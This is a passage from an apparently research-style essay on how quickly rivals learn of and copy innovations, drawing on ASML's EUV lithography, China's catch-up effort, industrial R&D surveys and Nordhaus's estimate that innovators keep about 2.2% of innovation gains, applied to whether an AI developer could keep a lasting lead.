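ASML's suppliers also have power over it. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so a rival would need another optics supplier, but ASML could hardly replace Zeiss either. ASML also can't decide alone who may use its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. The United States began pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to keep them out of China, and ASML has never sold one there.

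### How little of the chips' value ASML receives

ASML's revenue in 2025 was €32.7 billion ($39 billion), according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*. That was equivalent to about 5% of worldwide chip sales, which were roughly $800 billion that year. The revenue includes older machines and servicing, and ASML pays much of it to its suppliers.

ASML's share is smaller still for the most valuable chips. Suppose an EUV machine costs $250 million and runs 80% of the time for ten years, printing 125 wafers an hour. It makes about 8.8 million exposures, at just under $30 each. Even if a wafer needs 20 exposures, the machine adds less than $600 to the wafer's cost, excluding servicing. The processors made from one wafer of large AI chips can sell for more than $1 million in total.

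ASML probably can't charge whatever it likes, because it has few large customers and they could print some layers with DUV machines instead. But Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up* (2026) reports that demand now exceeds what ASML can supply, which should strengthen its bargaining position.

### Why Nikon and Canon fell behind

Japan had a head start in EUV research and two of the world's leading lithography companies, Nikon and Canon. Both made most of their own components and told outsiders little about their research. This gave them more control, but they had to solve every problem and carry every financial risk themselves. Nikon also spent years on a 157-nanometre light source that needed lenses made of a brittle crystal. ASML avoided this failed approach because Burn Lin, a TSMC researcher, advised it to keep the old light source and put water between the lens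 and the wafer. Nikon admitted in its 2013 annual report that its EUV work had not gone to plan, and its later annual reports did not mention EUV.

Hanson argued that groups that trade ideas outpace groups that work alone, and ASML's victory fits that well. It is not a clean test, though, since ASML's openness worked partly because the American programme kept out its rivals Nikon and Canon.

### How far China has come

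Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a prototype EUV machine that former ASML engineers, some working under false names, finished in early 2025 in a secret laboratory in Shenzhen. It produced EUV light but no working chips. The team had salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others through intermediaries. About 100 recent graduates took components apart and put them back together while cameras filmed their desks. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

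*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that the prototype had not yet produced any chips in August 2026. In October, Richard Yu of Huawei, the electronics company that helps coordinate the work, confirmed that Chinese EUV machines were in development but gave no timetable (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026).

| Milestone | ASML | China |
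|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 2006 | 2025 |
| Working or test chips | 2008 | 2028 (government target) or 2030 (people close to the project) |
| First commercial product | 2019 | No date |

AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* stresses that large-scale production matters more than a few working chips. ASML took 13 years to get from its 2006 prototypes to a commercial product. At the same pace, China would have one in 2038. These dates depend on what counts as a prototype, since ASML told Reuters it had one working in 2001. China could be faster because its engineers know the method works and can study ASML's version.

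In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex demonstrated an EUV light source with just over 15 watts of power, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. If the companies measure power in the same way, that is more than ASML had in 2010 but far less than the 250 watts it needed for volume production. The start-up expects to commercialise its source in three to five years, but the source is only one part of a machine. Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts doubt China can build a commercially viable machine within a decade. They suspect that such announcements are partly meant to attract funding and to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. Neither motive would apply to the Shenzhen project, which was secret.

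ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in November 2026 that China was 10 to 15 years behind in advanced chip technology, according to *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A senior manager at Zeiss put the gap in chipmaking equipment at about 15 years, according to the German report *EUV-Lithografie-Technologie* (2026). ASML's chief executive gave the same 10-to-15-year estimate in 2024, so either China has not gained on the leaders since then or the estimate is too rough to show it.

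The leading companies have kept improving their technology. ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source in 2025, and Intel has begun to ship chips made with the newest generation of machines, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product*.

### Export controls or difficulty?

Export controls explain most of China's lag in using EUV machines. Samsung and TSMC only had to buy the machines and learn to run them, not invent them. With the same access, a Chinese chipmaker could probably have been making chips with EUV within a few years of 2019.

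China lags in making these machines mostly because they are hard to make. Nikon and Canon failed at EUV without facing any export ban, and China also struggles with the older DUV machines, which ASML has sold there for decades. TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026) reports that China aims to build about five advanced DUV machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, whereas it imported 95 DUV machines in 2025. China's flagship model still uses Zeiss lenses, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in Stanciuc's *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (2026). Chinese companies have done well in other chipmaking equipment that the United States also restricts, such as etching machines, which suggests that lithography is unusually hard to copy.

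The DUV evidence may overstate how hard these machines are to build, because China's difficulties may partly reflect a lack of effort. While Chinese chipmakers could buy ASML's machines, they had little reason to risk using a worse domestic one. Fouquet says ASML held close to 100% of the Chinese market for almost 30 years, according to 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉* (2026).

For the same reason, export controls could delay or speed up China's effort to build its own machines. Reuters' sources say the controls have slowed China down, and the team in Shenzhen clearly had trouble getting parts. But China launched its drive to recruit foreign-based chip experts in 2019, a year after the American pressure began. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that a proposed American law against most remaining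 sales would speed up Chinese development. ASML has an obvious interest in this argument, since it expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China. Gladstone made much the same argument in 1843 against Britain's ban on exporting machinery.

### What kept copying slow, and whether AI research is similar

An ASML engineer once told the founder of a Chinese competitor that the competitor could not copy ASML's machines even with the blueprints. People take tacit knowledge with them when they move, as Samuel Slater did, and Reuters' sources say the Shenzhen prototype would have been nearly impossible to build without former ASML engineers. But Slater knew how to build most of a cotton mill, while no single engineer knows how to build an entire EUV machine, because that knowledge is spread across thousands of people in many companies.

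Suppliers now seem to be the tighter constraint. The Shenzhen machine lags mainly because the team could not get optics like Zeiss's, and hiring from ASML does little to fix that. Learning from machines in use will matter more once China has machines in factories. ASML had 314 EUV machines running at customers' sites in 2026, and its engineers share what they learn from each breakdown. A newcomer would have no such record, and chipmakers would have to risk expensive production time to help it build one.

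Like ASML, AI companies learn from systems in use, and AI researchers have tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running. But a thief can make an exact copy of a trained model, which isn't possible with a Zeiss mirror.

Specialised suppliers affect AI research mostly through chips. The leading American AI companies all rely on chips made with ASML's machines, so access to these chips gives them an advantage over Chinese competitors but not over each other. One of them could still gain a lasting lead by owning much more compute than the rest, since hardware takes longer to copy than software.

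Automated research might also make the machines easier to copy. ASML says AI could cut the time needed to simulate one component of the light source from 24 hours to seconds, and its rivals could use similar tools. But Zeiss's mirrors take months to make, and faster simulation does not shorten that. An AI project that pulled far ahead in software would still depend on ASML and its suppliers for more advanced chips until it could replace those companies with its own production.

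## How quickly rivals learn of an innovation and copy it

Rivals usually learn about an innovation much faster than they can reproduce it. Economists have asked companies how soon rivals found out what they were doing, and how much time and money a copy took. The answers are a better guide to how long an ordinary innovation stays exclusive than the water frame, the atomic bomb and the EUV machine, which people remember partly for being hard to copy.

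### How soon rivals find out

*How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), Edwin Mansfield's study of 100 American firms, found that rivals learned of a company's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, on average. They generally knew in detail how it worked within about a year of its development. If a product takes three years to develop, rivals therefore know about the project for at least half of that time.

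*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) surveyed 650 research managers in 130 American industries about how companies learn about each other's technology. The managers rated each method from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Independent research scored highest, at about 5. Taking a rival's product apart scored 4.8 for learning about products and 4.1 for learning about manufacturing processes. Hiring a rival's researchers scored about 4, and talking to its employees 3.6. A company that already works in a field can more easily recognise what a competitor has done, so a follower that stops doing its own research will probably become worse at copying.

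### Engineers who trade know-how

Companies sometimes share know-how with rivals deliberately. Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, interviewed managers at 11 American steel minimills, which make steel from scrap. His sample included the four largest producers, six others chosen at random, and Quanex, which he added because people at other mills had told him it behaved differently. At every mill except Quanex, engineers routinely shared proprietary know-how with other companies, sometimes including direct competitors. Some mills trained a competitor's workers for free.

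Typically, an engineer with a problem phones an acquaintance at another mill. The acquaintance helps if the answer isn't vital to his own company and the caller seems likely to know something useful in future. Nobody keeps count of these favours, but people feel obliged to return them.

The mills could keep a secret when they wanted to. One of them was the only minimill that could roll a particular shape, and it earned an extra $140 a ton for several years. For comparison, wire rod, a typical minimill product, cost $284 a ton to make in 1981. The mill lost its advantage when its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated its sales department.

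In pilot interviews, von Hippel and his students found such trading widespread among aerospace companies but rare or absent among makers of powdered-metal parts. It also depends on each side having something to offer the other. Chaparral, one of the two most inventive mills, admitted visitors only from companies that would admit its own people in return, and Quanex said it had nothing to learn from the others, though some of them disagreed. Informal trading can therefore keep companies of similar ability close together, as Hanson would expect. But a company far ahead of the rest would have little reason to trade, which is closer to Yudkowsky's parable about humans and chimpanzees.

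### What a copy costs

In 1981 Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first systematic measurements of how much it costs to copy a product legally. According to Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, they chose 48 recent products, more or less at random, from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies in the northeastern United States. Competitors had already copied 34 of them. For the other 14, the innovating company estimated what it would take to copy the product.

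On average, copying an innovation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. The cost of copying included research, a pilot plant or prototype, factory equipment, the start of production and marketing, and any work needed to get around a patent. The time ran from the start of the imitator's research until its product went on sale.

Copying costs varied widely around these averages. For about half of the products, copying cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as innovating. For about one product in seven, copying was no cheaper than innovating, often because the innovator's patents did not disclose know-how it had gained from making related products.

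Suppose a company spends four years and $10 million on bringing a new product to market.

1. At the average ratios, a copy costs $6.5 million and takes 2.8 years.
2. If a rival starts work when it knows in detail how the product works, a year after the launch, its copy goes on sale 3.8 years after the original.
3. If the rival instead starts when it hears about the project, 18 months after the innovator began, it finishes in year 4.3, about four months after the original goes on sale.

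The four-month figure is probably too low, because the rival would have to do most of the work before it could buy the product and take it apart. The 3.8-year figure fits the survey better, in which competitors copied 60% of successful patented products within four years of launch.

Patents often made copying only slightly slower or more expensive. The companies estimated that a patent raised the cost of copying by a median of 11%, so the copy in the example would have cost about $5.9 million without one. The increase was about 30% for prescription drugs, whose composition is often easy to work out. Companies thought patents had delayed the first imitator by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15%. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made copying easier by revealing what the company had kept secret.

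The average ratio also limits how much a poorer rival can copy. If a rival has half of the leader's budget and copying costs 65% as much as innovating, the rival can copy at most 77% of what the leader makes, even if it spends nothing on its own ideas. Several such rivals could together copy everything, but each would need to learn from the others. An actor that outspent everyone else by a wide margin could therefore stay ahead even if its discoveries leaked quickly.

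### Major innovations take longer to copy

Levin and colleagues also asked managers how long it would take to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to have a significant effect on the market. The table shows how many of 129 industries had each answer as their median response.

| Competitor's innovation | Up to 1 year | 1 to 3 years | Over 3 years, or not possible in time |
|---|---|---|---|
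| Typical product, unpatented | 85 | 39 | 5 |
| Major product, unpatented | 25 | 89 | 15 |
| Major product, patented | 8 | 64 | 57 |
| Major process, unpatented | 22 | 84 | 23 |

Mansfield's averages weight every product equally, but a few innovations usually account for much of the total value. If the important ones take longer to copy, the averages understate how long a leader's effective advantage lasts. Copying was also expensive in some industries where patents offered little protection, such as guided missiles and certain industrial machinery. Levin and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the products. Complexity is also part of why Nikon, Canon and China have struggled with EUV.

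For most companies, being first mattered more than having a patent. The managers rated lead time, the head start from being first, at 5.4 for protecting products and 5.1 for protecting processes. They rated patents, as a way to prevent copying, at 4.3 for products and 3.5 for processes. Drugs were the only heavily sampled industry in which most managers rated product patents above every alternative.

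Secrecy scored 4.3 for processes and 3.6 for products, because a company has to show customers what it sells but can hide how it makes it. An AI developer's training methods are processes in this sense, even if the developer sells access to the finished model.

Companies may have become more secretive since then. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) surveyed 1,478 American research laboratories in 1994 and found that companies relied most on secrecy and lead time, and that they used secrecy to protect products much more than in the earlier survey. Some of this increase may be due to a change in wording, because the earlier survey asked for a rating of each method from 1 to 7, while the new one asked what share of a company's innovations each method had protected. *Innovation and Appropriability* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2023) used a nationally representative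 sample of American companies from 2008 to 2015 and found that they still considered patents less important than trade secrets.

More secrecy should slow leaks. *R&D Spillovers, Appropriability and R&D Intensity* (Cohen and Walsh, 2000) compares industries in the 1994 survey and finds that where secrecy worked better, fewer laboratories said that information from rivals had suggested new research projects. Cohen and Walsh also estimate that such information leads companies to spend a larger share of their sales on research, so a leaky industry may innovate more as a whole. These estimates are less certain than the survey answers because they required separating cause from effect among several factors that influence each other.

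How quickly rivals learn of an innovation also differs between countries. *R&D spillovers, patents and the incentives to innovate* (Cohen, Goto and colleagues, 2002) found that more knowledge passed between rivals in Japan than in the United States, apparently in large part because Japanese companies learned more from each other's patents.

### Why citations suggest longer lags

Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006), in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, used scientific papers and patents instead of managers' opinions. They collected 230,000 papers published between 1981 and 1999 by the 200 American companies that did the most research, along with 640,000 citations to them in other company papers. They then fitted a curve of the form

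chance of a citation after *L* years = *a* × e^(−*bL*) × (1 − e^(−*cL*))

where *b* is the rate at which papers go out of date and *c* is the rate at which knowledge of them spreads. When *c* is small compared with *b*, as it was here, the last factor is approximately *cL*. The curve then peaks after 1/*b* years, and the average lag is 2/*b*.

Citations between companies peaked after 3.3 years for papers and 4.8 years for patents. The average lags were roughly 6.6 and 9.6 years. Mansfield's figures are much shorter, but he asked when rivals had the information, whereas a citation appears only after someone at another company has learned of the work, used it in new research and published the result.

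Even when researchers cited earlier papers from their own company, where nothing had to leak, citations peaked after 1.8 years. The remaining 1.5 years of the lag is close to Mansfield's estimate, although part of it is the wait for publication, which doesn't delay colleagues at the same company. Patents take longer partly because the US Patent Office in those years kept applications secret until it granted them.

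The peak is also an imperfect measure of how fast knowledge spreads, because it depends almost entirely on *b*. If papers in one field go out of date quickly, their citations peak early even if news of them spreads no faster than in other fields. The citation lags are therefore consistent with Mansfield's result but support it only weakly.

### Simultaneous invention

A leader can lose its lead even if nothing leaks, because a rival may come up with the same idea independently. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the theory of natural selection. They argued that once the necessary earlier work exists, someone is likely to take the next step. In the early 1960s the sociologist Robert Merton described 264 such cases that he and Elinor Barber had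 studied. In about a fifth of them the discoveries came within a year of each other, but in about a third they were at least ten years apart.

The historian Derek de Solla Price showed that chance could produce much the same pattern. If there are as many researchers as possible discoveries, and each researcher makes one at random, the number of people who make a given discovery follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. About 37% of the possible discoveries then have no discoverer, 37% have one, and 26% have two or more. Of the discoveries that anyone makes, about 42% have more than one discoverer. With three researchers for every possible discovery, that share rises to about 84%. A leader in a crowded field is therefore much more likely to have its discoveries duplicated than a leader in a field with few researchers.

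These lists include only duplicated discoveries, so they can't show how often duplication happens. Their compilers also had to judge whether two inventions were the same and whether the inventors had worked independently. Even where duplication is common, if a leader has made a long series of unpublished discoveries, each building on the last, a follower would have to rediscover most of them to catch up.

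### Whether knowledge now spreads more slowly

Some economists think knowledge now spreads more slowly from the best companies to the rest than it used to. In *The Best versus the Rest*, Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal (2019) studied the accounts of companies in 24 rich countries between 1997 and 2014. They compared the most productive 5% of companies in each industry with the rest. They measured both output per worker and multi-factor productivity, which is the output not explained by the amount of labour and capital used.

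The gap widened throughout the 2000s. Companies below the top group caught up more slowly than before, and companies in that group tended to stay there longer. In information and data services, the ratio between the very top and the rest rose by up to about 80 to 150% (0.6 to 0.9 on a logarithmic scale). In other services, it rose by about 35%.

In *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?*, Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates tried to explain this kind of divergence with a model in which leading and lagging companies compete in each market. They compared several possible causes and concluded that a decline in the spread of knowledge from leaders to followers best explained the American trends. They inferred this decline from how well the model fit the data, and did not measure how long companies took to learn particular secrets, as Mansfield had tried to do.

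Several other things could widen a productivity gap. Company accounts record revenue, so a company that uses its market power to raise prices looks more productive. Andrews and colleagues estimate that this explains less than a third of the divergence. Digital companies can also serve additional customers at very little cost, so a leader's productivity may rise with its sales even if its rivals know how its product works. The gap grew faster in industries where governments had done less to open markets to competition, which suggests that some followers faced legal barriers or had too little pressure to improve. Other economists have argued that very low interest rates encourage leaders to invest more than followers. The earlier version of *The Best versus the Rest*, published by the OECD in 2016, adds that switching from relying on production to relying on ideas may have become more expensive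 for lagging companies.

In *The New Goliaths* (2022), James Bessen argues that innovations now spread to rivals more slowly because large companies use in-house software that competitors can't buy and would find hard to rebuild. His explanation would fit an AI project that kept its best systems to itself.

New technologies seem to be crossing borders faster. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, cited by Andrews and colleagues, found that technologies now reach new countries sooner but that a smaller share of each country then uses them. Mansfield had earlier found that about 27% of the technologies American multinationals passed to their subsidiaries in other developed countries in the 1960s were less than five years old, compared with about 75% between 1969 and 1978.

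The divergence is between a group of leading companies and the rest, so it does not show that individual companies are escaping their closest competitors. In a typical industry, the top 5% is about 80 companies, and many of them must be keeping up with each other. Even the top 2%, which did pull away from the rest of that group, is about 30 companies. Slower diffusion would leave most companies further behind while several leaders continued to advance together.

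### Limits of the surveys

The main surveys of leaks and copying date from the 1980s and 1990s, before most researchers published online or shared code. They cover manufacturing, and Levin and colleagues surveyed only publicly traded companies, which excluded most start-ups. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner studied only products that were on sale, which rivals could buy and inspect. Rivals can't do this with an AI system that its developer uses only in-house.

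Manufacturing processes are the closest comparison in these surveys to AI innovations kept in-house, since companies also use them internally. Levin and colleagues found that major unpatented processes took only slightly longer to copy than major unpatented products, and that patented processes and products took about equally long. Keeping an innovation off the market therefore does not by itself guarantee a long lead. But information about processes leaks through people. Repair engineers and equipment salesmen who visited the minimills passed on what they saw, and staff talked to their counterparts or changed jobs. A project that relied on AI researchers and built most of its own tools would have fewer such leaks.

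Automation might also speed up copying more than it speeds up leaks. Suppose research in the earlier example became ten times faster for both companies, but the rival still needed a year to learn how the product worked. The total lag would fall from 3.8 years to about 1.3 years, but in that time the leader would make as much progress as it used to make in about 13 years. If leaks also became ten times faster, the lag would be less than five months, and the rival would be no further behind in technology than before.

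## How much of an innovation's value its maker keeps

An innovator usually has to cut prices to win customers, so it can lose much of an innovation's value even before rivals copy it. Copying then pushes prices down further. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus 2004), the source of the best-known estimate, concludes that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2% of the gains from innovation between 1948 and 2001. An actor that produced most of the world's innovations but kept so little of their value might never get rich enough to pull far ahead of everyone else, though that depends on what the 2.2% measures.

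### How Nordhaus reached 2.2%

Suppose a new method cuts the cost of making a chair from $100 to $90. If the inventor sells chairs for $90.70, customers gain $9.30 per chair and the inventor keeps 70 cents, or 7% of the saving. Nordhaus calls this share the appropriability ratio, *α*. It shrinks as patents expire, rivals imitate the method and better methods appear. If it erodes at a rate *λ* per year, the share that the inventor still keeps after *t* years is

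*α* × e^(−*λt*)

With *α* at 7% and *λ* at 20%, the inventor keeps 2.6% of the saving after five years and 0.9% after ten. Nordhaus calls this income Schumpeterian profit, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. It includes only profit above the normal return on investment and risk.

No statistics record *α*, so Nordhaus inferred it from company profits. If innovation lowers an industry's costs at a steady rate *h*, the remaining profits from all past innovations add up to a margin over cost of

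*αh* / (*λ* − *h*)

Margins should therefore widen when productivity grows faster. Nordhaus measured how much they widened in American business outside farming. Eight versions of the calculation put *α* between 5.9% and 10.4%, and he settled on about 7%. He could not estimate *λ* from the same data, so he assumed 20%, which fits the evidence on how long companies renew their patents.

The last step compares the innovator's gains with society's. Society's gain from the cheaper chair doesn't erode, because people go on making chairs by the better method. Nordhaus assumed that the economy grows by 3% a year and discounted future gains by 10% a year. For each dollar that an innovation saves in its first year:

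1. Society's total gain is 1 / (0.10 − 0.03), or about $14.29.
2. The innovator's total gain is 0.07 / (0.10 + 0.20 − 0.03), or about $0.26.
3. The innovator keeps 0.26 / 14.29, or about 1.8%.

The difference from 2.2% is probably due to rounding. Nordhaus's eight estimates of *α* average 8.3%, and using that instead of 7% gives 2.2%. His results range from 1.3% to 3.3%.

Slower erosion leaves the innovator with more if the initial share, *α*, stays the same, as the second column of the table shows. But Nordhaus also re-estimated *α* for other erosion rates, and the last two columns use the averages of those estimates.

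| Erosion per year | Share kept if *α* is 7% | *α* re-estimated from profits | Share kept with that *α* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 1.8% | 8.3% | 2.2% |
| 30% | 1.3% | 12.9% | 2.4% |
| 40% | 1.0% | 17.4% | 2.6% |

The profits in the data are fixed, so assuming that advantages last longer means assuming that each was smaller to begin with. Uncertainty about the erosion rate *λ* therefore matters little for the historical estimate, but a future innovator with an unusually durable advantage could keep a much larger share of the gain. One that kept the whole saving at first and lost its advantage at 20% a year would keep 26% of the total gain. If the advantage eroded at only 5% a year, it would keep 58%.

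### What the estimate leaves out

A company that spends $1 billion on research and earns only a normal return on it has no Schumpeterian profit, but it has still recovered its costs and can pay for another round of research. Innovators' income from their inventions can therefore be much more than 2.2% of the gains.

The estimate also compares American profits with American productivity, although some American inventions raised productivity abroad and some foreign inventions raised it in the United States. Nordhaus could not tell which way this distorts the result. Booms also distort it, because they raise both profits and measured productivity even without new inventions. However, ten-year averages, which should smooth out most booms, gave higher estimates of *α* than annual data did.

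An economy-wide average also hides large differences between industries. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, contrasts weather forecasting, where knowledge is public and forecasters can keep almost none of its value, with pharmaceuticals, where strong patents may let companies keep a large part. Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005) adds estimates for major industries and still concludes that innovators kept only a tiny fraction of the value overall.

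Nordhaus used the result to question the stock market boom of the late 1990s. He calculated that investors' valuations of computer, software and communications companies made sense only if those companies could keep about 90% of the gains from their innovations. If they kept 7%, faster innovation would have added about $410 billion to their value, but share prices implied closer to $5.8 trillion. He thought even 7% might be too high for these industries, because information is expensive to produce but cheap to copy.

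Schumpeterian profits were a little under 0.6% of output in Nordhaus's data. If a single company had made every innovation in a $10 trillion economy, it would have earned nearly $60 billion a year more than a normal return. That would be a huge profit for one company, but far too little to buy the rest of the economy.

### Returns on individual innovations

Other economists have compared the social return on research (the return to society as a whole) with the private return to whoever pays for it. Both are annual rates, like the interest rate on a loan. In 1977 Mansfield and his colleagues estimated both rates for 17 industrial innovations. They calculated how much each innovation saved its users and what the extra output was worth, then allowed for the innovator's prices, losses on the products it displaced, research that led to nothing and research done by others.

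The median social return was 56% and the median private return was 25%. The US National Science Foundation paid two consulting firms to repeat the exercise with 20 innovations each. Nathan Associates found a median social return of 70% and a median private return of 36%, and Foster Associates found 99% and 24%.

Most of Mansfield's 17 innovations were routine improvements, and he did not choose them at random. A study of innovations that reached the market could also exaggerate returns by leaving out failures. But when Mansfield's team examined all of one large company's spending on innovation between 1960 and 1972, the private return was still 19%, and the social return was at least about double that.

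A private return of 25% against a social return of 56% looks much better for innovators than a 2.2% share of the gains, partly because a rate of return and a share of the gains measure different things. Suppose a company spends $100 on an innovation that benefits society by $56 a year forever, a social return of 56%. The company receives $45 in the first year and 20% less each year after that, a private return of 25%. Discounted at 10% a year, society's gain is worth $560 and the company's income $150, so the company keeps 27% of the gain. After subtracting the $100 cost from both, it keeps $50 of a net gain of $460, or 11%.

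The remaining difference between 11% and 2.2% may arise because Mansfield examined innovations that companies had developed to make money, while Nordhaus used all productivity growth, including improvements that nobody owned.

### Separating knowledge gained from sales lost

Case studies can't easily trace who learned what from whom. In 2013 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen published a statistical method for doing this, using data on 705 American companies from the early 1980s to 2001. When one company does more research, others may learn from it but may also lose sales to it. These effects partly cancel, so measuring only the total effect could make it seem that little knowledge had spread.

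The economists separated the effects by measuring how close companies are to each other in technology and in products. Two companies are close in technology if they patent in the same fields, as measured by the cosine similarity between their shares of patents in each of 426 classes. Juhász and colleagues used the same measure to compare technical manuals with British patents. Two companies are close in products if they sell in the same industries, as measured by the cosine similarity between their shares of sales in each industry.

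The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Add up every other company's accumulated research spending, weighted by its closeness on the technology map. If one company has half its patents in batteries and half in motors, and another has half in batteries and half in coatings, their closeness is 0.5. The second company's $100 million of research therefore adds $50 million to the first company's pool of available knowledge.
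2. Do the same with closeness on the product map, to get a pool of research by rivals.
3. Estimate how a company's market value, patents, productivity and research spending change when each pool grows. The equations include a constant for each company and each year, much like Moser and Voena's.

This works because many companies use similar technology but sell in different markets, or the reverse. For example, two firms might both patent sensors while one sells cars and the other sells medical scanners. Each could learn from the other without losing any sales.

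A company and its technological neighbours might also do well together for reasons unrelated to learning. If demand for all sensors rises, every company in the field may do more research and sell more. The economists therefore used changes in federal and state tax credits, which made research cheaper for some companies than for others, depending partly on where their inventors worked. A tax credit in one state gives companies there a reason to do more research, but it shouldn't directly raise the productivity of a company in another state. If that company's productivity rises anyway, it has probably learned from their research.

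Bloom and colleagues estimated that one more dollar of research has a social return of 55.0% and a private return of 20.7%. Mansfield instead measured the average return on whole projects.

### Later estimates

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, applied the method to 1,985 companies, with most of the data running to 2015. When technological neighbours had done 10% more research, a company produced about 2.2% more with the same labour, capital and research of its own. When product rivals had done 10% more research, a company's market value was about 0.8% lower, but its productivity did not change noticeably.

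They calculated the two returns from these results as

social return = (*Y*/*G*) × (own effect + effect on neighbours) = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7%

private return = (*Y*/*G*) × (own effect + half the loss to rivals) = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.043) = 13.6%

Here *Y*/*G* is the median ratio of a company's sales to its accumulated research. The effects are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in output or market value for each 1% change in research. The "half" comes from assuming that lost output and lower prices each account for half of the fall in rivals' market value.

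About 94% of the social return comes from other companies learning from the research. About three-quarters of the private return comes from taking business from rivals, so most of the innovator's gain in this calculation is a transfer rather than new output.

These returns are based on ordinary correlations. With the tax-based estimates, the same formulas give a social return of about 70% and a private return of 13%. But the effect of neighbours' research on market value was only a third as large in the tax-based estimates, which suggests that some of the ordinary correlation came from booms that lifted whole fields.

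The ratio of social to private return was about 3 in the 2013 study and about 4 in the later one. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018), an earlier version of the later study, presents this as an increase, but the later sample includes many more small and medium-sized companies. Within that sample, the social return fell from 64% in 1985 to 61% in 2015 and the private return rose from 15% to 18%, so the ratio fell from about 4.3 to 3.4.

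The effect of neighbours' research on productivity was almost the same in 2010–2015 as in the late 1980s. This is some evidence against Akcigit and Ates's view that knowledge has been spreading more slowly from leaders to followers. But the sample contains only publicly traded companies that had applied for patents, so it provides little evidence about followers that do no research.

These estimates may count as spillovers some knowledge that companies paid for. Arqué-Castells and Spulber (2022), in *Measuring the Private and Social Returns to R&D*, collected data on technology deals between publicly traded American companies and found a smaller gap between social and private returns after accounting for them. The standard method substantially understates the private return, according to the University of Groningen's 2022 summary of the study, which has the same title. Lucking and colleagues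 reply that licence fees already reduce the buyer's market value, so knowledge that a company has paid for in full should not look like a spillover in estimates based on market value. But they calculate the social return from sales figures, which do not subtract licence fees.

The newest estimate, from Okumura's *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (2026), puts the social return at 6.24 times the private return for American companies with patents in 2015, compared with 2.62 under the standard calculation. Most of the difference comes from the private return. The standard calculation counts the full price of rivals' lost output as a gain to the innovator, but an innovator that takes over those sales has to pay for labour and materials to supply them, and usually has to accept a lower price. Leaving out that gain raises the standard ratio to 5.01.

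Okumura's figure uses the 2013 study's estimate of spillovers, so it is not independent evidence that knowledge spreads widely. Without those spillovers, the ratio would be only 1.14.

| Study | Kind of return | Social | Private | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mansfield, 17 innovations | Average | 56% | 25% | 2.2 |
| Nathan Associates, 20 innovations | Average | 70% | 36% | 1.9 |
| Foster Associates, 20 innovations | Average | 99% | 24% | 4.1 |
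| Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen | Marginal | 55.0% | 20.7% | 2.7 |
| Lucking and colleagues | Marginal | 57.7% | 13.6% | 4.2 |
| Okumura | Marginal | – | – | 6.2 |

### Why low profits do not mean that rivals catch up

*How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, cites the 2.2% as evidence that consumers gain most from innovation. That is a fair reading, but the figure does not show that rivals learn the other 97.8% of what an innovator knows. Suppose an AI company finds a secret way to halve its costs and passes nearly all of the saving on to customers to win market share. It keeps a small part of the gain, but its rivals learn nothing. Lower prices help rivals' research only if the rivals buy the product and use it in their own laboratories. That could happen with AI systems that do research, if the leader chose to sell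 them.

The erosion rate is more relevant to catching up. At 20% a year, an innovator's advantage halves in about three and a half years, close to the 3.8 years a rival needed to launch a copy in the earlier example based on Mansfield's averages. But Nordhaus assumed this rate, and it combines copying with patent expiry and the arrival of better products.

His formula for the profit margin, *αh* / (*λ* − *h*), also shows how a leader could escape the usual pattern. For a company that makes all of its industry's innovations, with *α* at 7% and *λ* at 20%, the margin is about 0.4% of cost if its costs fall by 1% a year, 7% if they fall by 10%, and 21% if they fall by 15%. As *h* approaches 20%, the margin grows without limit, because the company makes new advances faster than it loses the benefit of old ones. This resembles Yudkowsky's argument that a leader's gains can compound. But if the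 benefit of old advances eroded faster in proportion to the rate of innovation, the margin would not change.

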